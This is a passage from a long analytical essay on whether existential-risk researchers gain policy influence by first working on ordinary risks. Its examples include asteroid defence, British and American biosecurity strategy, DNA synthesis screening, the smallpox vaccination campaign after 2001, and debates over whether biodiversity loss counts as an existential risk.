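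Epidemiologists are not representative of humanity, yet ministries take their advice on vaccines without consulting an assembly, because ministers answer to parliament for the decision. An existential risk researcher who gives the same advice should not face stricter rules. Stricter rules make more sense when her advice depends on how much living people should give up for those not yet born, since no training makes anyone an expert on that. The objection therefore has little force against the bird flu plan itself. It has more force if she later uses her access to argue for sacrifices on behalf of the distant future, because an official's trust in her would not amount to public consent.

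### The case for and against "existential security"

Governments already use the language of security for urgent dangers. In *Existential Security: Towards a Security Framework for the Survival of Humanity* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed using it for human-made threats to humanity as a whole, such as dangerous technologies. National security protects states, and human security, a newer idea, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears argued that neither was suited to these threats, so he called for a policy of existential security to protect humanity.

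Sears borrowed from the theory of securitisation, which scholars of the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value and so justifies exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, who introduced the idea, was wary of extending security to subjects such as the environment, because it tends to divide people into "us" and "them". Sears was more hopeful that security language could make existential risks a more urgent priority for governments and justify measures they would not otherwise consider.

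Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, praise Sears for raising the subject but doubt that security language can be moved so easily from the nation to the species. Someone has to speak for humanity, and they fear that powerful states would do it and present their own interests as everyone's. Talking about a single threatened humanity can also hide large differences in how much people contribute to the risks and how exposed they are to them.

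They also distinguish threats from risks. An army massing on the border is a threat, and the emergency ends if the army goes home. The risk that someone might one day make a dangerous pathogen in a private laboratory never ends, so measures against it might not either. As a warning, they cite Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what would be necessary if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. One possibility it discusses is for everybody to wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could step in quickly.

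Hobson and Corry's essay is short and theoretical, and does not examine any government that has adopted existential security. Cremer and Kemp give historical examples from the United States, which passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and greatly expanded surveillance. The danger of a sudden nuclear war also led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to keep much of its nuclear policy secret. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. However, leaders may also use such powers when a crisis is already going badly.

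These cases make it plausible that a government would misuse a threat to human survival, but the governments were responding to hijackers and missiles, not to researchers' wording. It is hard to say how much an academic framing would add to that risk. Sears could also point out that fear of nuclear war helped produce arms control treaties.

The indirect route does not require security language. An adviser who helps a health ministry plan for more hospital beds remains within ordinary politics, which may be safer than warning of a threat to humanity. But some mainstream issues are also security issues. One Horizon fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls, and studied whether those controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Bioterrorism funding after the 2001 attacks also brought biosecurity closer to national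 defence. Researchers who earn credibility in security work may have to accept secrecy and a tendency to see other countries mainly as rivals.

### Asteroid researchers and the weapons laboratories

Astronomers who studied asteroid impacts faced a similar choice of partners. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor 2007) examines how a small group of them had spent about twenty years promoting the idea that an asteroid could hit the Earth and destroy civilisation. During that time they met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme nicknamed Star Wars, despite concerns about putting weapons in space.

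Both groups had something to gain, because the astronomers wanted people to take their subject seriously and the end of the Cold War had left the weapons scientists short of work. At a 1992 meeting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, participants discussed schemes for blowing asteroids into billions of fragments with nuclear bombs. The visiting astronomers were surprised that the weapons scientists never publicly challenged one another's presentations, however outlandish, and were franker only in private. Time magazine reported a suspicion that the Star Wars scientists were using asteroids as an excuse to revive their jobs. It also reported that the Defense Department had budgeted for Clementine, a spacecraft that would fly past an asteroid. Clementine mapped the Moon in 1994, but a malfunction prevented it from reaching the asteroid.

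Mellor attributes the alliance to the kind of story the astronomers told. They described the danger in a form familiar from science fiction, in which technology saves the world at the last moment. Such a story needs a weapon at the end, and she argues that this drew them towards military solutions and helped make war in space seem legitimate. Her study suggests that researchers who attach their cause to a larger one risk giving a powerful partner a respectable purpose without meaning to.

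The study does not suggest that the astronomers hid their aims. They talked about the destruction of civilisation from the start, so they are a poor example of the indirect route. A study of one field also cannot establish how much of their later standing they owed to the weapons scientists. In July 1994 telescopes around the world observed fragments of a comet striking Jupiter, which probably did a great deal to make impacts seem real.

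The alliance did not silence dissent either. Jay Melosh, an expert on impacts, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that it was "really bizarre" to see weapons designers willing to work together on the biggest bombs ever. He spent years arguing that hitting an asteroid with a heavy object would be safer. He suffered a setback in 2013, when the American energy secretary signed an agreement with Russia that could have led to joint work by nuclear weapons scientists on asteroid defence. But when NASA first tested deflection in 2022, it used his preferred method, crashing an unarmed spacecraft into a small asteroid.

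Some people still worry that a country could use deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards an enemy, although Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that it would make a poor weapon. Governments also have to agree on how they would respond to a real asteroid. In December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that initially seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) argues that the episode showed the need for international agreements to be ready before the next one appears.

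## Whether credibility in biosecurity carried over to catastrophic risks

If credibility carries over from ordinary risks to extreme ones anywhere, it should do so in biosecurity, where the two are closely related and much the same officials deal with both. Researchers who worry about the worst pandemics have also been in close contact with governments for about ten years, especially in Britain, and much of what they asked for is on record. They got a fair amount of it, but it is much harder to show that this was because officials had come to trust them on ordinary outbreaks.

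### One field for several kinds of outbreak

Specialists in health security have long treated very different disasters as one subject. *Protecting the Nation from Health Security Threats* (Inglesby and Cicero, 2017) puts the anthrax letters of 2001, SARS, Zika, Ebola, accidents in high-containment laboratories and the discovery of smallpox in an unsecured box in a single list of shocks. The remedies also overlap, because a hospital with too few ventilators has the same problem whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory.

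Prevention is less unified than detection and treatment. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety and biosecurity in the twenty-first century* notes that governments have traditionally used public health measures against natural outbreaks, safety rules against laboratory accidents, and disarmament against weapons. It adds that investigators cannot always tell which kind of outbreak they face, as the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows. Expertise should therefore carry over more easily in detecting and treating disease than in preventing it. A specialist in hospital infection control, for example, may know very little about how companies sell synthetic DNA.

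### A name for the worst outbreaks

In July 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced a definition of global catastrophic biological risks that its researchers had written for the journal *Health Security* (*Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, 2017). The definition covers events in which a biological agent could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and companies could not control even together. The agent might be natural, released on purpose or escaped from a laboratory.

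The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require that humanity be unable to recover, so an event far short of extinction could meet it. The examples range from future influenza pandemics to artificial organisms, so an official who already had an influenza plan could start from something familiar.

The Open Philanthropy Project, the foundation that later paid for AI fellows in Washington, funded the centre's work on these risks. Jaime Yassif, who worked for the foundation, wrote one of the ten commentaries that accompanied the definition. Others came from researchers at Harvard and Stanford and from the World Health Organization.

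That summer, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) made a much blunter case, arguing that advanced bioweapons could threaten human existence. It held that the probability might be low, but that reducing it could still be more cost-effective than work on smaller outbreaks, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The paper made this case directly, in a journal that biosecurity specialists read. By 2017, then, people in the field could discuss extinction openly with one another, though this had taken a foundation's money and a respected host as well as good arguments.

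### How experts reacted to the idea

The Johns Hopkins researchers then tested their own term, "global catastrophic biological risk". *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports 44 telephone interviews from 2017 with people from 11 countries and 19 disciplines. The researchers asked what would count as such a risk, how to prevent or contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively. About 26 interviewees worked in universities and only about seven in government, so the study is better evidence of how experts expect officials to react than of how officials do react.

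Most interviewees thought first of natural pandemics such as the Black Death or the influenza of 1918. Those who named engineered pathogens considered them more likely to do permanent damage, since no natural pandemic has yet stopped humanity from recovering. One interviewee would not call an outbreak existential if it killed fewer than five billion people, but still thought that worrying about outbreaks of that size meant worrying about ones that kill 5,000, because large outbreaks begin as small ones that nobody controlled. That reasoning applies less well to an attacker who releases a pathogen in twenty airports on the same day.

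Interviewees criticised the new term more often than they praised it. One feared that listeners would roll their eyes at another prediction of the apocalypse. Others said it could look like a "boutique interest of the developed world" to countries where malaria and tuberculosis were killing children every day. Interviewees most often advised stressing co-benefits, as Baum does for pandemics. Schoch-Spana and colleagues therefore recommend using "pandemic" as a stand-in for the whole category, offering solutions along with warnings, and choosing middling scenarios over the most extreme ones.

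A minority disagreed. One interviewee contrasted preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a major hurricane, and warned that "routinizing" catastrophic risk was politically dangerous because the issue would not get the planning and money it deserved. This is a serious objection to the indirect route, because a ministry may narrow the subject an adviser hoped to raise to fit the work it was already doing.

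Several interviewees also saw national security officials as natural allies because they are used to thinking about worst cases. If that is right, an adviser might not need to work on influenza first to win them over. Treasuries looked harder to persuade. One interviewee said that a treasury minister asks what creates jobs and wealth and where the big risks are, and does not count health among them. That interview took place in 2017, and few treasury ministers would have said the same in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

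In 2018 the team interviewed another 20 people, most of whom had helped bring nuclear winter, bioterrorism or climate change to public attention. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who did most to publicise nuclear winter, was famous for his work in planetary science and television. The public still listened to him on nuclear winter, and he made it a national topic in 1983, before his group's paper appeared in *Science*. But his reputation as an opponent of nuclear weapons made some people suspect the science, and other researchers thought the extreme war scenarios in the early papers were manipulative. So Sagan may have lost some standing with other audiences as he gained the public's attention. An adviser on pandemics could face the same trade-off if she took her warnings to the newspapers.

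### Eighty questions for Britain

The Cambridge researchers were more cautious. In July 2019 the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC) launched in the House of Lords to mark the first anniversary of the government's Biological Security Strategy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's report that autumn. A workshop followed in Cambridge to choose the most useful research questions for British biosecurity.

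*80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how its questions were chosen. A panel of six, including Catherine Rhodes and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part. The participants came mainly from universities and government agencies, including the environment department and the Foreign Office. They consulted 168 other people and had 450 questions after the organisers merged duplicates. Next, 32 participants voted for the best tenth of the questions in each category they knew well. Finally, 35 met for a day to rewrite the top-voted questions and sort them into gold, silver and bronze, then moved a few up or down until 80 were gold.

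None of the 80 questions mentions a global catastrophe or human extinction. Fifteen concern invasive species, including one about the risks of importing soil. The rules of the exercise probably contributed. Each question needed a factual answer that did not depend on value judgments, and questions about interventions needed a measurable outcome, which is hard to supply for something that has never happened. Kemp and colleagues admit that they took no specific steps to find neglected questions about improbable but very damaging events. They suggest that a future workshop appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view.

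This looks a lot like the routinising that the Johns Hopkins interviewee had feared. Researchers from a centre for existential risk helped run the exercise, and it produced an agenda that any agriculture ministry could have endorsed. Still, several of the questions matter for extreme risks without mentioning them: whether custom DNA synthesis poses a threat, how to protect against diseases nobody has yet identified, and how to manage "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. The workshop also let CSER's researchers meet officials who would handle such problems, which is the kind of access the indirect route requires.

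### What the British government adopted

Britain's first Biological Security Strategy, from July 2018, already covered pandemics, deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and research that others could misuse. Researchers on catastrophic risk who wanted the government to do more about these subjects therefore did not first have to persuade it to take them up.

In February 2022, the government asked for evidence to help it write a new version of its biological security strategy. CSER, BioRISC and several university partners responded. Their *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) recommended a national body to coordinate policy, a larger role for academics and civil society, more education in biosecurity and bioethics, and closer links with environmental policy. None of these four main recommendations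 mentions catastrophe or extinction. A parliamentary committee had already proposed a national centre for biosecurity in December 2020, and the government had turned it down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that had passed on Toby Ord's recommendations about AI, made a similar proposal in 2021.

The government granted part of this in its *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023. It promised a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office, a dedicated minister who would report regularly to Parliament, and a leadership council. The council was mainly a forum for the life sciences industry, whereas Hobson and colleagues had wanted members from across politics and civil society. The government also promised a "Biothreats Radar" to track dangers as they appeared, regular exercises, and progress towards surveillance that does not depend on knowing in advance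 which pathogen to look for. Such surveillance resembles the observatory in Shulman and Thornley's programme and would be especially useful against an engineered pathogen that no existing test could identify.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CSER both had authors on Rose, Nelson and colleagues' *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, which particularly welcomed the new arrangements for leadership and accountability. Both organisations had reason to be pleased, but many others had also advised the government. The call for evidence drew 118 responses, according to Freshfields' *UK biological security strategy* (2022). Claiming the coordination unit as a success for existential risk research would therefore require showing why the other respondents deserve less of the credit.

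In his foreword to the new strategy, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that the world was increasingly vulnerable to "biological threats with catastrophic impacts", and gave another pandemic, a terrorist attack and resistance to antibiotics as examples. But he was writing about dangers on roughly the scale of Covid-19, which had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The Johns Hopkins definition sets a much higher bar, requiring a disaster that governments together could not control. Neither Dowden's foreword nor the executive summary mentions human extinction.

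Orders for synthetic DNA show the researchers' influence more clearly. A laboratory can send a company a genetic sequence and receive the matching DNA in the post. To screen an order, the company checks the sequence against those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In October 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ran a workshop for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on the difficulties of screening. A year later DSIT published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which sets out what the government expects of suppliers and customers, though compliance is voluntary.

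In a policy paper on regulating engineering biology, the UK Government wrote that wider access to synthetic DNA might bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk". A reader would not learn from this that some supporters of screening are thinking about the end of civilisation. The description may be accurate for the average DNA order, and officials may have chosen it to reassure an industry they wanted to encourage.

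McFadden (2024), the minister responsible, told Parliament in October 2024 that the new Labour government had adopted its predecessor's 2023 strategy. The researchers also kept their access. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament in February 2026, Vallance (2026) said that DSIT regularly consulted the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which sat on one of its advisory panels. The month before, the department had invited the think tank to present its cost-benefit analysis of DNA screening.

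The government's latest full statement is the *UK Biological Security Strategy: Implementation Report*, published in July 2026. In its foreword, the minister Darren Jones wrote that Covid-19 had shown biological risks to be "an existential threat to our way of life". The word "existential" now appeared in a ministerial foreword, but Jones applied it to a way of life, which people can lose and later regain. Elsewhere in the report, officials name mirror biology as a possible longer-term danger. Mirror biology involves building organisms from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some biologists fear that immune systems could not recognise them.

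Officials also reported that 14 departments and agencies were using the Biothreats Radar and that the government had held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It had announced more than £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, including £1 billion for the government's animal health laboratories at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Despite the name, the money is mostly for laboratories, not the coordinating centre that the researchers had asked for. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* judges that the government is carrying out the strategy at some pace, but lists the screening guidance as still voluntary.

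In August 2026 The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were planning further protections. By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and disbanded the technology department, DSIT. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had much of its recorded access through that department. Its contacts there may move to other ministries with their work, but they may also leave government or be reassigned to unrelated areas such as pensions.

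### American rules on research and DNA orders

The United States has gone further than Britain in restricting dangerous research. The debate there is mainly about gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading through the air between ferrets, to learn how it might evolve. The government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS for three years, then allowed funding again under closer review in December 2017.

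In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended such funding elsewhere until officials wrote a stricter policy, and required them to revise the 2024 rules on DNA screening for federally funded scientists. The order cited the risks of widespread death and harm to the economy and national security, but did not mention extinction.

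Researchers on catastrophic risk had wanted tighter control of such experiments for years, but Trump's order is weak evidence that they had earned trust. Many Republicans believed that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and they were angry that American money had supported research there. They would probably have wanted restrictions even if the field of existential risk had never existed.

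The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has concentrated on making DNA screening easy to accept. Hayley Severance, who helps run its biological programmes, says NTI worked with companies to develop the Common Mechanism, free software that suppliers can use to check orders. Companies that can screen cheaply have less reason to oppose a rule requiring them to do so. NTI also holds exercises for senior leaders, including one at the Munich Security Conference with simulated news broadcasts. Severance wants officials to understand how an incident would affect their own families and constituents, but without "scare tactics".

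Her colleagues are more explicit with other specialists. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) address biological events that could damage civilisation badly enough to jeopardise its long-term survival, and they call Covid-19 a "warning shot". An official who knew only the exercise could easily miss how bad NTI thinks an outbreak could be, although NTI's website openly invites readers to sign up for news of "solutions to existential threats".

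NTI now says that the executive branch has designed a workable screening system for federally funded science, but that Congress still needs to cover everyone else. A start-up that pays for its own research could therefore remain outside the rules. British laboratories are in a similar position as long as their guidance is voluntary. The American and British governments have both accepted screening in principle, but neither requires it of every buyer and seller.

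### Covid-19 and other explanations

Covid-19 is the obvious alternative explanation for most of this, and the British government gave it as a reason. In the UK Government's letter to a parliamentary committee, *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, a minister explained that the new strategy kept the 2018 framework and updated it, in particular for the lessons of the pandemic. The government had spent £321 billion on its response by then, so it would have known without advice from Cambridge philosophers that another pandemic would be expensive.

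Covid-19 readily explains the vaccine factories, pandemic exercises and minister in charge, which might be expected of almost any government after such a disaster. It explains DNA screening less well, because screening would not stop a virus that jumped from an animal to a person. Screening is therefore the best British candidate for credibility transfer, but the government had other reasons to act on it. The United States had already published guidance, and a British spokesperson later boasted to The Star that Britain was the second country to do so. Advances in AI had also made deliberate misuse a more pressing worry.

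Money and careers may also explain some of the access. Yassif moved to NTI from the foundation that funded the Johns Hopkins work. Piers Millett, who wrote about extinction at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, was at an international biosecurity organisation by 2023 and joined in the response to the British strategy. Both were already working on the worst risks when they took their new posts, so their careers show the field placing its own specialists more than officials extending their trust from one subject to another.

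One witness from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience better fits the theory that credibility carries over. She told a UK parliamentary committee that she had trained in infectious disease epidemiology, modelled diseases and worked at the Johns Hopkins centre before focusing on deliberate misuse. But the committee may have invited her because she knew about DNA screening, regardless of her earlier work.

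Mirror biology suggests that specialists can sometimes get a hearing for a catastrophic risk without first working on ordinary ones such as bird flu. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and called for an end to research aimed at creating them. Some of the scientists had done such research themselves. Within two years the danger had appeared in a British government report. Unlike most researchers on existential risk, these scientists already had authority on the subject they were warning about, as the atomic scientists did in 1945.

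To show that credibility had carried over, someone would have to find an official who first relied on a researcher for help with an ordinary outbreak, later took her advice on a much worse one, and would not have taken the same advice from a stranger. The official's own account would help, especially if emails or minutes from the time supported it. A comparison with countries that suffered badly from Covid-19 but had no comparable group of researchers would also help. If those countries adopted DNA screening as quickly as Britain, the British researchers probably made little difference. The strongest evidence would be the adoption of measures that only a far worse pandemic could justify, because a government that just wanted to avoid another Covid-19 would have no reason to adopt them.

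A fair test would also count refusals, which CSER's policy guide left out. Without them, the British record supports much the same conclusion as the guide. In the condition b + pqV − d > v, the chance of access (p) looks fairly high, but there is very little evidence about the chance that trust carries over (q).

### The precedent of bioterrorism after 2001

The closest thing to a documented case of credibility transfer in biosecurity is that of Donald Henderson. He ran the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox from 1966 to 1977, which gave him about as much standing on infectious disease as anyone alive. In the 1990s he used that standing to warn that terrorists might spread disease, a subject that most doctors then left to soldiers and the police. In 1998 he founded the Johns Hopkins centre that later defined global catastrophic biological risks. Its researchers helped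 to run Dark Winter, an exercise in which senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States.

Even so, the specialists whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed said that politicians paid little attention before the attacks of September 2001. One had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff, but heard from members of Congress on 12 September. Another thought the anthrax letters, which killed five people that autumn, had done more to raise awareness than his own efforts. This fits Kingdon's model well. Henderson and his colleagues had built a reputation over years and had proposals ready, but the policy window opened only after an attack.

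Congress then passed laws in 2004 and 2006 to speed up the development of drugs and vaccines and to support biodefence. Critics called this the securitisation of health and argued that research on anthrax and smallpox took money from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which were already killing many people. Some scientists also blamed that work for cuts to basic research. The physician Victor Sidel feared that other countries would mistake American biodefence for preparations to attack. He and Barry Levy also complained that domestic health had lost money, but they blamed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so their complaint is a poor measure of what biodefence itself cost.

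Defenders replied that the anthrax letters had exposed real weaknesses. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, pointed to failures in detecting the threat, cleaning up buildings and coordinating the investigation. Better laboratories and disease surveillance would also help with natural outbreaks, and health departments could have staff hired to prepare for bioterrorism work on SARS or influenza. Henderson rejected the idea that preparing for biological weapons meant condoning them.

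The smallpox vaccination campaign is the hardest part of the record to defend. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers who might have to treat the first victims of an attack. The government hoped for about 500,000 volunteers in the first stage and got about 40,000. No one had caught smallpox for more than twenty years, whereas the vaccine carried a small risk of serious illness. Some recipients developed inflammation of the heart. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April 2003, several months after vaccinations began.

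Critics said the campaign pulled nurses and planners away from other public health work, including preparations for other kinds of attack. Its defenders could answer that health departments learned how to organise a mass vaccination, and that the country would have been grateful if an attack had come. Both accounts are plausible, and the balance of harm and benefit probably varied between departments. A large city with new federal money might have gained staff, while a rural office with two nurses might have had to cancel its childhood vaccination clinics for a month.

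Henderson's generation persuaded the government that smallpox was a serious threat, but when the government asked hospital staff to accept the visible risks of vaccination for protection against a threat they could not see, most declined. Specialists in extreme risks could make the same mistake after another disaster. Officials who trust their warnings would still have to win over the people who will carry out the plan, and those people may never have heard of the specialists.

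## Whether work on sustainability and disaster planning reduces catastrophic risk

An influenza plan could also help against an engineered pathogen, but it is harder to say how a restored wetland or a county flood plan would affect human survival. If such work has no effect, as the critics in the 2019 exchange suspected of a biodiversity review, then b is close to zero in the condition b + pqV − d > v, and the work is justified only by the access it brings. Disaster planning has one clear advantage, which is that planners already keep lists of hazards, so a researcher can ask them to add a global catastrophe without changing the subject.

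### Direct causes and risk factors

People who disagree about whether work on sustainability and disaster planning reduces catastrophic risk often disagree about where existential risk comes from. Some think nearly all of it comes from a few technologies. Ord's estimates fit this view, with AI and engineered pandemics accounting for most of the risk and environmental damage other than climate change for only about 0.1 percentage points. Others think the condition of a society matters as much as the hazard that hits it. Disaster researchers have long worked on this assumption, since an earthquake that kills twenty people in a town with strong buildings may kill twenty thousand in a town with weak ones. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued that existential risk researchers had concentrated on hazards and neglected how vulnerable and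 exposed people were.

A direct cause, such as a virus that killed everyone, brings about the catastrophe itself. A risk factor makes a catastrophe from some other cause more likely, or makes recovery less likely. A famine that led two nuclear powers to fight over a river would be a risk factor even if few people starved. Ord proposed measuring a risk factor by how much the total risk we face would fall if the factor were as low as possible.

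Suppose, with invented numbers, that existential risk this century is 13% in a world with enough food and 14% in a world with repeated severe shortages. If the chance of such shortages is 30%, the total risk is:

(0.7 × 13%) + (0.3 × 14%) = 13.3%

The shortages therefore contribute 0.3 percentage points, three times Ord's figure for direct environmental damage. A programme that halved the chance of shortages would remove 0.15 points. So someone could believe that technology will directly cause almost any existential catastrophe and still have good reason to work on food. But the result depends on the rise from 13% to 14%, which nobody has measured. If shortages raised the risk only to 13.1%, they would contribute 0.03 points, and the same programme would remove 0.015. John, the most persistent critic in 2019, had asked for evidence about the size of such effects.

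### Three arguments about biodiversity

John first pointed to the Eocene, a warm period that began about 56 million years ago, which he said had thousands fewer genera (groups of related species) than today. He wrote that people have made about 1% of species extinct and would need at least another 200 years at the current rate to bring the world back to Eocene levels. Thousands of new species appeared in the Eocene, so he saw no reason why humans, who are more numerous and more adaptable, should find such a world uninhabitable.

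Neither Belfield nor Ó hÉigeartaigh answered this directly. The Eocene shows that mammals can do well on a planet with fewer kinds of living things, but it is much weaker evidence about whether eight billion people, who depend on a few crops that grow in particular places, could feed themselves while the number of species was falling. Farmers would also have decades to adjust, not the millions of years that Eocene animals had.

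John's second argument was that ecosystems seldom collapse suddenly under pressure. If damage usually builds up in proportion to its cause, people can see what they are losing and stop. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that, as far as he knew, John was right about the evidence, and that a CSER-linked project trying to review it had struggled to find enough in the literature. This was a considerable concession, because the centre's announcement of Dasgupta's review had warned of sudden and catastrophic shifts, though it called their likelihood uncertain. But a shortage of studies supports John's argument less than many studies finding only gradual change would.

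Finally, John argued that people depend on the ecosystems around them and not on the worldwide number of species. When Polynesians settled Hawaii, they wiped out many species, with almost no effect on people elsewhere. He expected other regions to notice such losses and avoid repeating them. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that biodiversity was still declining in Europe, despite its wealth and its policies to stop the decline. He also cited a European estimate that failing to act could eventually cost the equivalent of 7% of world output a year. John distrusted the estimate and correctly pointed out that a large economic cost need not have anything to do with extinction. But the continuing decline in Europe is evidence against his expectation that people will learn in time.

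John replied by quoting a paper from one of CSER's conferences that Belfield had cited in support of his own view. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) reviewed the planetary boundaries, a set of proposed limits on how far people can safely disturb the Earth. They judged that biodiversity loss probably does not pose an existential risk. The data mostly come from small experiments in which plants grow less well when there are fewer species, or from fisheries whose catches become less steady. The number of species in a given place often stays stable because new species replace the ones that disappear. Kareiva and Carranza thought losing 90% of all species might be apocalyptic, but said nobody was forecasting it. They could not see how losing half would end civilisation, as long as the number of species in each place stayed roughly stable.

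They reached the same conclusion about land use, nitrogen, phosphorus, chemical pollution and particles in the air. They thought that climate change, disruption of the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification do pose existential risks, because these can reinforce themselves, take a long time to show their effects and interact in surprising ways. However, they used "existential" to mean the end of civilisation as we know it, in one region or everywhere, so a drought that destroyed one country's society could qualify. Because this definition is fairly broad, their finding that biodiversity loss does not pose an existential risk is stronger than it looks, and their finding that the other three do is weaker.

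They also dismissed most of the boundaries one at a time, even though their main worry was interactions between different kinds of damage. Clearing a rainforest counts as a change in land use, which they thought fairly safe. But the forest returns water to the air that later falls as rain on distant farms, so enough clearing could disturb the freshwater cycle, which they thought dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for studying biodiversity rested on interactions like this one.

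*Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point from the critics' side. If the world ever lost 99% of its species, the post argues, the real danger would be whatever caused the loss, probably a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster. It adds that people would by then be closely managing the few species that kept them alive, so a further loss would resemble a farming disaster. This is persuasive about extinction but less reassuring about a war that begins because harvests have failed, which is the sort of effect a risk factor has. Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, thinks the existing definitions of "existential" are not much use for assessing ecological threats, and the trouble over Kareiva and Carranza's definition suggests he has a point.

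The environment has continued to deteriorate since 2019. According to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which funds and publishes work on global risks, scientists now judge that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. The seventh was ocean acidification, so people have crossed all three boundaries that worried Kareiva and Carranza most. Crossing a boundary does not mean that a catastrophe has begun. Kareiva and Carranza said, for example, that there was no solid evidence that existential risk suddenly rises at the proposed limit for carbon dioxide.

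### Britain's security assessment of ecosystem collapse

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems*, published in January 2026, concludes with high confidence that the degradation and collapse of ecosystems abroad threaten British security and prosperity. The assessment drew on a review of the scientific literature and five workshops with 81 biodiversity experts, who voted on what would make the loss of an ecosystem most damaging to Britain. The scale of the impact came first, with 70 votes. The assessment identifies six regions that combine at least three of the five features with the most votes: the Amazon, the Congo Basin, the Himalayas, the northern forests of Russia, the northern forests of Canada, and the coral reefs and mangroves of South East Asia.

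The officials see a "realistic possibility" that the reefs and northern forests will start to collapse from 2030, and the rainforests and mangroves from 2050. British intelligence uses that phrase for a chance of about 40% to just under 50%. The officials have low confidence in the dates, but high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse if current losses continue. They describe the exercise as a reasonable worst case and not a scientific report, so it is not a forecast.

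It bears on two of John's arguments. On sudden shifts, the officials report that the Amazon would probably collapse if people cleared 20% to 25% of it and temperatures and fires also increased. People have already cleared 17%. The true threshold could be higher or lower, and the officials admit there may be other thresholds they don't know about. This is more specific than anything Belfield offered in 2019, but it is an estimate of something nobody has observed.

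Modern Britain depends much less on local food than Hawaii did before European contact. It imports 40% of its food, and South American soy makes up 18% of its animal feed. The UK government also cites 2010, when heat, drought and fire destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat harvest. Russia banned exports, world prices jumped, and unrest followed in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique. Trade can therefore spread the effects of a local failure, but it can also relieve them, since a country whose harvest fails can usually buy grain elsewhere. The officials worry most about two or more of the world's main farming regions failing at once, because trade would then stop providing this relief.

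The worst outcomes the assessment describes are hunger, migration, terrorism and war, and it does not include human extinction. It places only moderate confidence in its findings on human costs and less in those on security risks. The assessment therefore makes it much harder to call ecosystem loss irrelevant to global catastrophe, but it does not settle how much that loss adds to existential risk. An official could learn from it that food shortages could make wars more likely, but not whether the chance of a nuclear war would rise by a tenth or by a thousandth.

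The government does not seem to have been eager to publicise it. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says officials released it quietly in January after Downing Street reportedly delayed it from October. It carries the environment department's name, but *Biodiversity loss emerges as national security threat* (2026), a trade news report from CMS, says it is understood to be the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers on intelligence. If both accounts are right, even the government's intelligence analysts can find it hard to get a hearing for a very bad scenario.

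### What the Dasgupta Review said

Dasgupta launched his review at the Royal Society on 2 February 2021. In his speech, later expanded and published as *The Economics of Biodiversity* (Dasgupta 2021), he said that economists had once been able to study urgent questions while leaving nature out of their formal reasoning. The review tried to bring nature back into that reasoning. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), no national finance ministry had previously authorised a full assessment of nature's economic importance.

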